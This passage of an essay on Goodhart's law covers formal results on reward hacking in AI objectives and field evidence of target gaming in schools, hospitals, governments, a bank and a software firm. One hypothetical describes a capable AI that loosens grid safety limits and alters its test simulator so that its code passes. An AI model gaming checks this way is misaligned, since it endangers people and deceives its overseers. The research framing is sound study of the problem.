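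Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Well-being is hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, that diversity and well-being start at 7 each, that none can go below 0, and that the system treats the members of each pair alike:

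| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | What designers value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the objective works well, because revenue and engagement were neglected and giving up a little diversity increases both a lot. After the halfway point, each further gain in revenue and engagement is worth less than the diversity given up for it. The final step adds 0.14 to the objective and takes away 1.86 of what the designers value, leaving them worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall for every pair of rewarded qualities.

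Their main theorem gives two conditions under which a machine that keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete objective of this kind will eventually push the person's welfare below any level they name, however sensibly they chose what to mention. First, pushing the world ever further in any direction must eventually make the result either unachievable or worse than any standard the person sets. This holds if, for example, each additional amount of a thing adds less value and uses more resources than the last. Second, at least one omitted thing must be able to fall far enough.

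The theorem assumes that the machine keeps going and nobody changes its instructions. In the table, a designer who stopped it halfway would have got the best possible result. It also assumes that the omitted things compete with the rewarded ones for resources, as reasoning competed with basic skills for the teacher's time in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. If good engagement made communities happier, the omission would do less harm.

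### How rarely a proxy is safe everywhere

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour that raises its expected value lowers the expected value of the true reward. They proved that if the system may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy that ranks behaviour differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance.

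An example with three outcomes shows why:

| | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 2 | 3 |
| Outcome B | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the outcomes correctly, and its only error is to exaggerate how good A is. A system that always produces B earns 1 on both scales. If it switches to a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of C, the proxy rises to 1.2 while the true reward falls to 0.8. To rule out every such gamble, the proxy has to match the relative sizes of all the differences between outcomes, as well as their order.

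If the system must choose one of the three outcomes with certainty, it cannot take the gamble, so the proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the system chooses from a finite set of behaviours or never randomises.

Their standard is very strict, because a single harmful switch makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever make that switch. The normal measure with a correlation of 0.7 also misranks many pairs of schools, but it is still well worth using. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more practical definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. This definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some existing behaviour, and it counts such a proxy as hackable if fully optimising it gives worse results than that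 behaviour. The recommendation system meets this definition because it started at 16 and ended at 14.14.

### Why a less capable system may do better

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much a designer would have to tell a very capable AI system to make its objective safe. They considered objectives that score outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A robot that understands the world perfectly and pursues a randomly chosen objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and very few arrangements are good for people. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two results.

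One of their examples is a system that writes software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of power cuts and the results of simulated tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading is too high. A capable system could therefore reduce power cuts by loosening the safety limits, and alter the simulator so that its code still passes. A system that made random changes would rarely get one accepted.

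Their theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information the objective must contain. In its simplest version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe:

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ chance that a given outcome is achievable) × bits per outcome

The designer writes the objective before the system has discovered what it can achieve, so the objective has to identify a safe outcome for each situation the system might face. If one outcome in a million is safe, and the designer would accept a 50 per cent chance of safety, the formula behind the last term gives about 9 bits. If any given outcome is also achievable in only one situation in a billion, the objective needs at least 9 billion bits, or about a gigabyte.

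A gigabyte fits easily on a phone, but Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure. They suppose that specifying a single outcome for a coding system might take terabytes, and that the system would need perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. Whether their bound is manageable or hopeless therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

It also assumes that the value of one outcome can't be used to infer the value of any other, so a system told that one blackout is bad would learn nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to known groups of equally valuable outcomes. They argue that the number of situations to cover could still be just as large, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

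Their more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law, is that limited capability can make a flawed objective useful. However little information the designer can supply, there is some objective containing no more than that which, if optimised weakly enough, gives better results than an uninformed system. The only condition is that some behaviours that look equally good in advance must sometimes turn out better than others. Similarly, in the table of flukes, accepting the top 1 per cent was better than accepting either the top 10 or the top 0.1. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable objective and level of pressure exist, so designers cannot use it to work out how much pressure the objective they already have can take.

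### What nobody has measured

Most of these results depend on the tail of the discrepancy, which nobody has measured in a real case. To measure it, a researcher would need to know the true value of G for the most extreme candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi list studying tails in real applications as future work.

The nearest attempt is by Kwa and colleagues, who examined two openly available reward models. They scored tens of thousands of text sequences, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one set of random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with a very high reward. The best they found was so improbable that producing it once in 100 times would have incurred a KL penalty of over 13 and raised the average reward by about 0.02. This is some evidence that the two models had light tails, but the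 study measured the rewards, not the errors in them, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Other researchers have seen reward models fail when optimized heavily, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because the errors are not independent of the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system with 100,000 possible settings and a measure that underestimated how far the content would change users' tastes. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting that scored highest on the measure was worth only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. They think this kind of feedback, in which a system changes the people it serves, could produce heavy tails in practice, though they do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence.

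Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot find out in advance where a general-purpose AI system's objective will break down, because nobody can write down the true goal. They also regard strong failure as a plausible default and conclude that optimisation needs a limit. The first claim is well founded, but treating strong failure as a plausible default is harder to defend, because judging which outcome is likely requires some knowledge of the tail, which they argue is inaccessible.

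An ordinary accuracy check can miss the problem. If a ministry using the fluke-prone measure inspected 100 schools at random, it would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no flukes and concluding that the measure was perfect. Inspecting the ten highest scorers out of 10,000 would probably reveal the flukes, provided that the inspectors could judge those schools' true quality.

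## What happened when schools, hospitals, firms and governments set targets?

The models show how a target can make its measure unreliable, but only field evidence can show how often this happens. A score rises whether people serve the goal or game the measure, so researchers need a second measure of the goal with no reward attached, such as a supervised retest, an exam in a different subject, a death rate or a satellite image.

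### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills mainly to tell teachers and parents how a child was doing. The city then began to penalise low scores. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and a school that failed to improve could lose its entire staff. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score to move up a year.

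Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who raised scores by cheating, for example by correcting pupils' answer sheets. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave between 1993 and 2000, and they calculated two indicators for each class. The first picks out classes with a large gain one year and a small one the next, since pupils do not keep knowledge that they never had. It ranks each class's gain against all others, from 0 to 1:

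indicator = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks at 0.5 both years scores 0.5² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.5. A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 0.95² + (1 − 0.10)², or about 1.7. The second indicator combines several signs of tampering, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a run of hard questions, or missing easy questions while getting hard ones right.

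Each sign can have an innocent explanation: a gifted teacher produces large gains, and a teacher who spends months on fractions produces similar answers. But in ordinary classes the two signs hardly ever occur together. If they were unrelated, only 0.25 per cent of classes (5 per cent of 5 per cent) would be in the top 5 per cent on both. The actual share was 1.1 per cent for each subject test. From excesses of this kind, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year.

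In spring 2002 the school system let the researchers check their method by retesting over 100 classes under supervision, a few weeks after the official exam. The classes most likely to have cheated had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest their gain shrank to 12.6. For classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, the gain was 20.6 points on the official exam and 21.1 on the retest, so the method could distinguish good teachers from cheats.

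When Jacob and Levitt tested the method by correcting six answers on real answer sheets for half of a class, it missed the changes more than 40 per cent of the time. It was also not designed to detect milder help, such as giving pupils extra time.

Cheating increased after the reforms raised the stakes. Classes one standard deviation below average became about 1.1 percentage points more likely to show signs of cheating on a given test, an increase as large as the average rate over the whole period. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change, and few of them were in schools at risk of probation. No elementary school on probation actually lost its staff in those years, so the threat alone was enough.

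This evidence does not show that the reforms failed. Jacob and Levitt measured cheating, and the randomly chosen classes they retested kept most of their gains. They also cited several earlier studies suggesting that such policies can raise achievement.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya and India

Two randomised trials tested whether rewarding teachers for test scores makes pupils learn more. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya that the government considered particularly in need of help. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered prizes in 50 of them, chosen at random. The prizes went to all the upper-grade teachers in the schools with the best or most improved district exam results. They ranged from bed linen to a suit, and were worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary.

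The charity had anticipated some gaming. It counted only pupils who had enrolled before the programme started, so schools gained nothing by recruiting bright ones. It also gave very low marks to pupils who missed the exam, so schools had no reason to keep weak pupils away.

In the second year, the schools with prizes scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the formula that decided the prizes, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Roughly two-thirds of that gain came from higher attendance at the exam, because the formula gave absentees a lower mark than a pupil would get by guessing every answer. Exam attendance rose by 7 percentage points, but the dropout rate did not fall.

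Scores on the exam rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. On a separate exam that the charity set, with no prizes attached and mostly fill-in-the-blank questions, the effect was close to zero. Teachers in this area missed about a fifth of school days, and the prizes did not improve their attendance. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but their pupils' reports showed no difference from the other schools. The number of exam preparation sessions did increase. A year after the prizes ended, the schools' lead on the formula had disappeared.

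The estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the effects on the two exams is not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't rule out that pupils learned somewhat more. But it shows that most of the improvement on the formula came from something other than learning.

The Indian trial had a better result. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied a representative sample of government-run rural primary schools in Andhra Pradesh. The economics blog Marginal Revolution gives the size as 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils (*Teacher Performance Pay*, 2009). The researchers assigned schools at random to bonuses for individual teachers, bonuses for the school as a group, a grant, an extra teacher, or nothing. Bonuses depended on how much pupils' average scores improved on tests run by outsiders, and averaged 3 per cent of annual pay.

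After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language, which would move an average pupil to about the 61st and 57th percentiles. Muralidharan and Sundararaman reported gains on both conceptual and mechanical questions, and also in subjects that earned no bonus. The gains in unrewarded subjects are the strongest evidence against gaming, because teachers who were only chasing the bonus would have had reason to neglect those subjects, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model.

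A trial can also look successful because the weakest pupils leave before the final test. PDEL's *Teacher Performance Pay*, a summary by a research centre at the University of California, San Diego, reports no difference in the number of pupils who left and no sign of gaming. It also reports that the bonuses were three times as cost-effective as the grants and extra teachers.

The size of the reward probably doesn't explain why the trials had such different results. A bonus of 3 per cent of annual pay is 36 per cent of a month's salary, which is within the range of the Kenyan prizes. However, only 24 of the 50 Kenyan schools won a prize.

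### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

In 2000, patients in England could wait up to 18 months for planned hospital treatment. According to the Office of Health Economics post *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, the government cut the maximum wait to 12 months in 2003, 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. From 2001 to 2005 it also published annual ratings of zero to three stars for NHS trusts, which run hospitals in the public health service. Managers of trusts that did badly faced strong sanctions.

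Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, described the system as targets combined with an element of terror, and compared it to the Soviet regime, which succeeded at first and later collapsed. They argued that governing this way assumes both that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole and that measurement problems and gaming do not matter. In a second article, in the *BMJ*, they examined the star ratings. Reported performance had improved on the key targets, but trusts may have manipulated data to meet some of them, according to a summary of the article. Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, found from documents and interviews with senior officials that the classic kinds of gaming from Soviet planning had appeared in British public services more widely.

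To judge how much of the improvement was real, researchers need to know what would have happened without the targets, which signs of manipulation cannot show. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the change in England with the change in Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the target regime. Suppose the share of patients waiting over six months fell from 25 to 10 per cent in England and from 20 to 17 per cent in Scotland. England might also have improved by 3 percentage points without the targets, so the method attributes the other 12 to them.

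Propper and colleagues applied this to the shares of patients on the list who had waited over 6, 9 and 12 months. The targets lowered these shares in England relative to Scotland. Published and unpublished data both showed this reduction, though its size differed between them.

This comparison cannot separate the effect of the targets from the effect of anything else that changed only in England. Because waiting times were themselves the target, false reporting could make the English improvement look larger. The comparison also doesn't show whether hospitals neglected other patients to shorten the lists. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) examined that question in the same two countries and found that waiting times fell without any apparent decline in other aspects of patient care, though it covered only the aspects that were recorded.

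### Deaths under the four-hour target

Deaths are a better check on a hospital target because they are hard to falsify and matter more than waiting. From 2004, English emergency departments had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. The government later cut this to 95 per cent. Managers who missed the target risked dismissal, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

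A doctor who hasn't finished with a patient after three hours and fifty minutes can get around the rule by admitting them to a ward, which stops the clock whether or not they need a bed. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the target did lead doctors to admit more patients and treat them more intensively.

Their method relies on bunching, which here means a spike in the number of patients leaving just before four hours and a shortage just after. Without the target, that number would change smoothly from one ten-minute interval to the next. Researchers can estimate the smooth curve from times well away from the deadline, then work out how much the target changed when patients left. By this estimate, patients affected by the target spent 21 minutes less in the department, and their mortality fell by 14 per cent.

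Either shorter waits or extra admissions could have saved lives. To separate the two, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients by how ill they were and how crowded the hospital was. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, but did not fall more where admissions had risen more. In an article for VoxEU, an economics research site, they acknowledged that this comparison is not causal evidence. The main estimate also depends on whether they drew the smooth curve correctly.

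Later evidence on waiting supports them in part. When NHS England was planning to abolish the four-hour target, Black argued in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (2022) that it should be kept. Black relied on a study of two years of complete English records, which found that patients who waited much longer than four hours before admission were notably more likely to die. Australia introduced similar rules from 2009. A study of 16 hospitals there found less crowding but, according to Open Forum, could not establish whether fewer patients died within 30 days. This evidence is too mixed to endorse four-hour limits outright, but the English study is still a clear case of a target that distorted medical decisions and apparently saved lives.

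### Growth figures and satellite images

Governments produce their own growth figures and benefit when their economies appear to be growing. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) tests whether they exaggerate by comparing reported GDP with satellite measurements of each country's brightness at night. Richer places tend to use more light, which a government cannot easily fake.

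If GDP in democracies grows by 3 per cent when night lights grow by 10 per cent, but autocracies report growth of about 4 per cent for the same increase in light, the autocracies may be overstating their growth by a third. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent on average, so a reported 5.4 per cent would really be 4 per cent.

Light is only a proxy for output, and the relation could differ in autocracies for innocent reasons, such as relying on industries that need little lighting. Martinez found that a large set of country characteristics did not explain the gap. An earlier version of the paper offers even more convincing evidence. It reports that the gap widens in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid and no longer gains by looking poor. A country's mix of industries is unlikely to change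 at those same times.

Martinez also compared the components of GDP. He told the Harris School of Public Policy in an interview that autocracies did not inflate their trade figures, which other countries can check against their own. They exaggerated public investment and government consumption, for which there is no outside record.

Democracies can overstate growth too. In a working paper that used the same kind of satellite data, Chan and co-authors found that overstated growth preceded gains in popular support. An overstatement of about 1 per cent was associated with a 0.5 per cent rise in the share of voters who intended to back the government.

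These studies measure the gap between reported and actual growth, but they do not test whether wanting better figures also led governments to run their economies better.

### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo wanted its existing customers to use more of its products, so it set its branch staff demanding sales goals. According to a 2016 order from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), employees met these goals by opening accounts that customers had not asked for and moving money into them from the customers' real accounts so that the new ones looked active. Each account counted towards the employee's target and pay.

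Wells Fargo's own analysis found 1,534,280 deposit accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 that customers may not have authorised. About 85,000 of these incurred fees, totalling some $2 million. Including credit cards, the total was over two million accounts, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties, according to the CFPB. A trade news report, Dodd Frank Update's *OCC terminates 2016 Wells Fargo consent order over illegal sales practices* (2024), says that investigators eventually found more than three million.

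According to a later order from the SEC, the American securities regulator, thousands of employees were involved between 2002 and 2016. They forged records and also sold accounts that they did not expect customers to use. Managers who looked only at the number of accounts could not tell the results of either practice from real sales. People inside the bank called many of these practices "gaming".

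The orders establish that the fraud was widespread, but they do not estimate the overall effect of the quotas, and there was no comparison group of branches without quotas. The 1.5 million figure is for accounts that customers may not have authorised, so some could have been genuine.

### A company that told its programmers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. He chose to measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average rose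 from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

The easiest way to game this measure is to split one change into two, but He and colleagues found little sign of that. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. New features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The timing is also evidence against gaming. Output barely moved when the company announced the target, but it rose by about 12 per cent when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

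The length test is weaker than it looks, because AI tools had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests by the end of the study, and such tools can produce long code with little effort from the developer. He and colleagues say their checks are evidence against gaming but do not show how valuable the added code was.

The target did not cover review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality did not suddenly drop. That figure would not capture slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

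It is also unclear how much of this the target caused. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the company gave them unlimited access to the tools. In the main estimate, which compares each developer only with colleagues in the same month, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level rather than doubling it. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were not clearly different from zero. The target may have mattered mainly by encouraging people to try the tools.

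Another study suggests that a doubling of pull requests overstates what reaches customers, though no target was involved. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to Eastwood's account of the study for MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent, the number of projects by 50 per cent and the number of releases by only 30 per cent. The 180 per cent figure includes autonomous agents, for which the researchers did not estimate releases. Without those agents, coding activity rose by 140 per cent, a fairer comparison with the 30 per cent rise in releases. App stores received more new apps, but downloads and reviews did not rise with them.

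The researchers attribute this to the stages people still do themselves, such as testing and review. A firm that measures the early stages of the work will exaggerate the gain more than one that measures later stages. Merging comes just before release, so the software company's measure was better than lines of code, but it still didn't measure anything a customer would notice.

### How often do people game targets?

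None of these studies drew a random sample of targets, so they cannot show how often targets in general are gamed. Even within one organisation, the rate depends on what counts as gaming. Cheating in Chicago occurred in at least about one classroom in twenty, but the share would be much higher if coaching and exam technique also counted. The Wells Fargo orders give a number of suspect accounts, but not their share of all the accounts that staff opened. The 35 per cent figure for autocracies is an average, so it could reflect modest exaggeration everywhere or gross exaggeration in a few countries.

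Famous cases are a poor guide to how often targets fail, because scandals are reported more readily than targets that worked. A regulator publishes an order when a bank's staff open false accounts to meet a quota, but has nothing to investigate when the quota leads them to sell accounts that customers want. Successful gaming also goes unreported, as Jacob and Levitt's simulations show, and an organisation that discovers some has good reason to keep quiet. These two biases work in opposite directions, and it isn't known which is larger.

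The evidence supports the narrower claim that in a large system with serious stakes, some people will probably falsify the measure if they can, and that their number can rise quickly when the stakes rise. Legal ways of raising the measure, such as the Kenyan preparation sessions, can affect the results more than fraud does.

### How often does the goal improve anyway?

Studies that looked for real improvement often found it. Pupils in India learned more, English patients waited less, and fewer emergency patients died. In Kenya, the separate exam showed no clear gain. The Chicago, GDP and Wells Fargo investigations looked for false reporting and did not examine whether the same pressure also did some good. Nobody has measured the value of the extra code at the software company.

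Someone who reads mainly about cheating will conclude that targets fail, partly because of what the researchers chose to study. But gaming and improvement can occur together. For example, English doctors admitted patients to meet a deadline, and deaths fell. If people game a target, that is a reason to check progress toward the goal directly, but it doesn't settle whether to drop the target.

### What separates the good results from the bad?

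Comparisons across countries and professions are only suggestive, because there are few cases and any two differ in several ways. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and they suggest that it matters who controls the number. In Chicago, signs of cheating on a given test were 0.67 percentage points more common where teachers gave the exam to their own pupils. They were 0.84 points less common in mixed-grade classes, where pupils took two different exams at once and tampering was harder. Both differences are large compared with the average of 1.1 per cent. The GDP figures show the same pattern, with government spending inflated but trade statistics left alone in the same national accounts. Control may also have mattered in India, where outsiders ran the tests.

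Having outsiders run the measurement prevents people from forging results, but it doesn't stop them from working only on what is measured. The education authorities set the Kenyan district exams, and teachers still found ways to raise their scores under the formula without teaching more. The outcome seems to depend on whether the easiest way to improve the measure also serves the goal. Getting an enrolled pupil to sit an exam takes a teacher little effort and teaches the pupil nothing. The most direct way to shorten a hospital wait, however, is to treat the patient sooner, which is most of what the patient wants. The Indian tests included conceptual questions, which teachers cannot easily prepare pupils for without teaching the subject.

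The harshness of the penalties explains the differences between these cases less well. English hospital managers and Chicago school staff could both lose their jobs, yet patients apparently gained in England while some teachers in Chicago altered answers. Within Chicago, though, the new penalties increased cheating in the classes most exposed to them. Strong pressure plausibly makes people do more of whatever raises the number, which would make it most dangerous where the number is easy to fake.

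Propper and colleagues also suggested that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance has to improve. There was such agreement about long waits in the English health service. But agreement alone is not enough. All the Kenyan teachers surveyed supported the idea of incentives, and 83 per cent thought the prizes had gone to the right schools, although the teachers may have been telling the charity what it wanted to hear.

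People also need time to learn how a scheme works before they can exploit it. In Kenya the lead on the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, after teachers had seen the first prizes handed out. The Indian gains were measured at the end of the second year, and the software company's figures stop ten months after the announcement, so neither result shows how teachers or programmers would behave after a decade under the same target.

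## Do metrics change what people want as well as what they do?

The Chicago teachers who changed their pupils' wrong answers to right ones presumably knew that the pupils had not learned the material. People who game a measure in this way keep their old aims and exploit the gap between the measure and the goal. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks measures can also change people's aims. In what he calls value capture, a simplified outside measure takes over from a person's or group's own richer values. A teacher whose values had been captured would believe that the purpose of teaching is to produce high scores.

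If a ministry stops paying for test scores, a teacher who was only gaming them has no reason to continue, but a captured teacher, who has come to value the scores themselves, still has one. Capture also makes it harder to notice when the measure diverges from the goal, because people who have adopted the measure no longer look for the goal behind it.

### What counts as value capture

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) opens with a holiday that Nguyen's relative took with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

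His definition has three conditions. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, they encounter an explicit version of some value, usually simplified and often a number, in their surroundings. Third, that version comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life without being modified, whether or not they agreed to this.

Much everyday use of measures falls outside the definition, because people treat the measure as a proxy and decide for themselves when to follow it. Someone who wants to feel stronger can adopt a step goal, check after a few months whether it is helping, and drop it if it isn't. An applicant who wants to reform immigration law can consider law school rankings, because a prestigious school will give her influence, and still choose a lower-ranked school that prepares her better for the work.

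Capture can also leave a person's stated values unchanged. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth while judging each of her articles by how often it is cited. Nguyen calls this application capture. A survey of values would miss it, since her answers would not change.

He considers himself an example of value capture. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* quotes him saying that he entered philosophy to think about the meaning of life, became obsessed with the rankings of journals and departments, and wrote technical work that bored him. Eventually he asked himself why he had given up better-paid careers to do that. His earlier values must have survived in some form, or he would have had no standard by which to find the work boring. One person's recollection can illustrate what capture feels like, but not how common it is.

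### Why a clear number wins the argument

Nguyen bases part of the explanation on psychology, where people more readily believe a statement that is easy to take in, even when the ease comes only from repetition or a legible font. Everyone is familiar with numbers, so an applicant may trust a school's rank, however it was produced, over her own vague sense that another school would suit her.

Clear goals are also pleasant. Players in a game know what they are trying to do and how well they have done, while parents raising a child seldom know either. Adopting a step count as a goal brings some of that clarity into ordinary life.

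Numbers have another advantage when people must justify themselves to others. It is hard to explain to a stranger why climbing makes you happy and running doesn't, but anyone can understand that one school ranks above another. Nguyen has seen groups agree that they care most about something like curiosity and then base their daily decisions on whatever figures were available.

### What is lost if the measure is accurate?

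Nguyen's complaint about targets, unlike most, would remain even if the measure were perfect. Even if a wristband never miscounted steps and walking improved the average wearer's health, a wearer with bad knees who would have loved swimming would still lose something by adopting steps as her aim.

The argument draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people learn which specific aims suit them by living with them for a while and noticing whether they feel interest and enjoyment or boredom and dread. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He flourished once he began to look for elegant climbs and to do them with as much control as he could. Someone captured by the scale cannot adjust their aims in this way, because the scale is fixed and has to be adopted whole.

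Nguyen thinks a better scale would not solve the problem, because institutions need measures that distant people can apply in the same way. He takes an example from Theodore Porter's history of quantification. The English once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support an average family. It was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so a king who gave each soldier one hide gave them all roughly the same living. But only local people could say how much land made a hide. An official in a distant capital could administer acres much more easily, although ten acres might feed one soldier well and leave another hungry.

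Taking part in setting the measure helps only somewhat. Nguyen joined a campaign to defend the humanities at his university, whose members chose their own targets, including 5 per cent more humanities posts. He wanted to push for creative work too, but nobody could see how a changing group of representatives would track creativity over the years. He calls this value swamping. Even though the targets were the members' own, working on a large scale filtered out what they could not easily count.

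In an earlier version of the paper, Nguyen argued that the harm was a loss of autonomy. He gave up that argument after reading feminist philosophers on how far even autonomous people get their values from others, and he now leaves the question open. He now argues instead that people who tailor their values end up with better ones. This is convincing for hobbies, where a person's own enjoyment is good evidence, but much less so for values that protect other people. The landlord who heaped his bushels tailored a measure to suit himself, and a judge who finds equal treatment tedious has no reason to relax it.

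Nguyen accepts that some aims are worth standardising, such as cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. He proposes "value federalism", in which people pursue some values at the largest scale, some in small communities and some alone. This is sensible, but it leaves people to work out which values belong at which level.

### Why scores free players and confine students

If crude numbers narrow people's lives, we would expect games to narrow them too, since a board game may award one point per cow and two per gold piece. Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) is about this puzzle, and he explained his answer in a Tanner Humanities Center podcast interview, *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*.

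He starts from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily taking on unnecessary obstacles for the struggle of overcoming them. A marathon runner, for example, could reach the finish line faster by car. Crossing the line is the runner's goal, while the purpose is whatever makes the run worth doing. A climber who fails every climb that day can still go home with a clear head, which was his purpose in going. Players care about the points for a while because caring about them produces an experience they want.

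Nguyen argues that they can do this safely because they remain in control of the score. Someone who dislikes poker can play chess instead, or change the rules, but a student cannot opt out of her grade point average. He adds that players can lose this freedom, as when basketball is someone's only way out of poverty, and that work becomes more like play as people gain control over it. He therefore thinks that employers copy the wrong feature of games when they add points and levels to jobs that people cannot leave.

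The freedom to stop cannot be the whole answer, because Nguyen's leading example is the Fitbit, which its owners could have taken off at any time. When the interviewer, Scott Black, suggested that play is necessarily temporary, Nguyen replied that its being voluntary matters more. Black seems to have been partly right. A board game ends after an evening and its points stop mattering, but a step count starts again every morning, so Fitbit wearers never reach a natural moment to ask what the count was for.

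### How would anyone know that aims had changed?

A reward can change what people do without changing what they want, so a change in behaviour is not enough to show value capture. A better test is to remove the reward and see whether they carry on. The Kenyan schools' lead on the prize formula did not last after the teachers' prizes ended, as one would expect if the teachers had wanted the prizes and never came to value the formula.

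Citing the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, Nguyen says that the committee behind the Human Development Index published it with a long report on how poorly one number measures quality of life. Governments largely ignored the report and became intent on improving their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. This is better evidence of capture than a response to money would be. But a government can use a good rank to impress voters and other governments, so it may have wanted the rank to serve aims it already had.

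### Law schools and the magazine that ranked them

The most detailed evidence comes from American law schools. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* published a list of the top 20 in 1987, based on the opinions of 96 deans. In 1990 it began ranking the schools annually, using a formula that combined opinion surveys and measures of performance. From 1992 it ranked every accredited law school, while in other professional fields it ranked only the top 25 or 50 schools.

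*Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007) draws on 140 interviews with law school administrators, faculty and staff, brief interviews with 93 prospective students, admissions statistics, and, for comparison, interviews with 30 business school administrators. Law schools were spending more on marketing to raise their scores in the rankings' opinion survey, and more on scholarships for applicants whose grades and test results would improve the incoming class's figures. Jobs in admissions and career services had come to centre on managing the numbers, and other expertise counted for less. Staff at schools that dropped in the rankings became demoralised.

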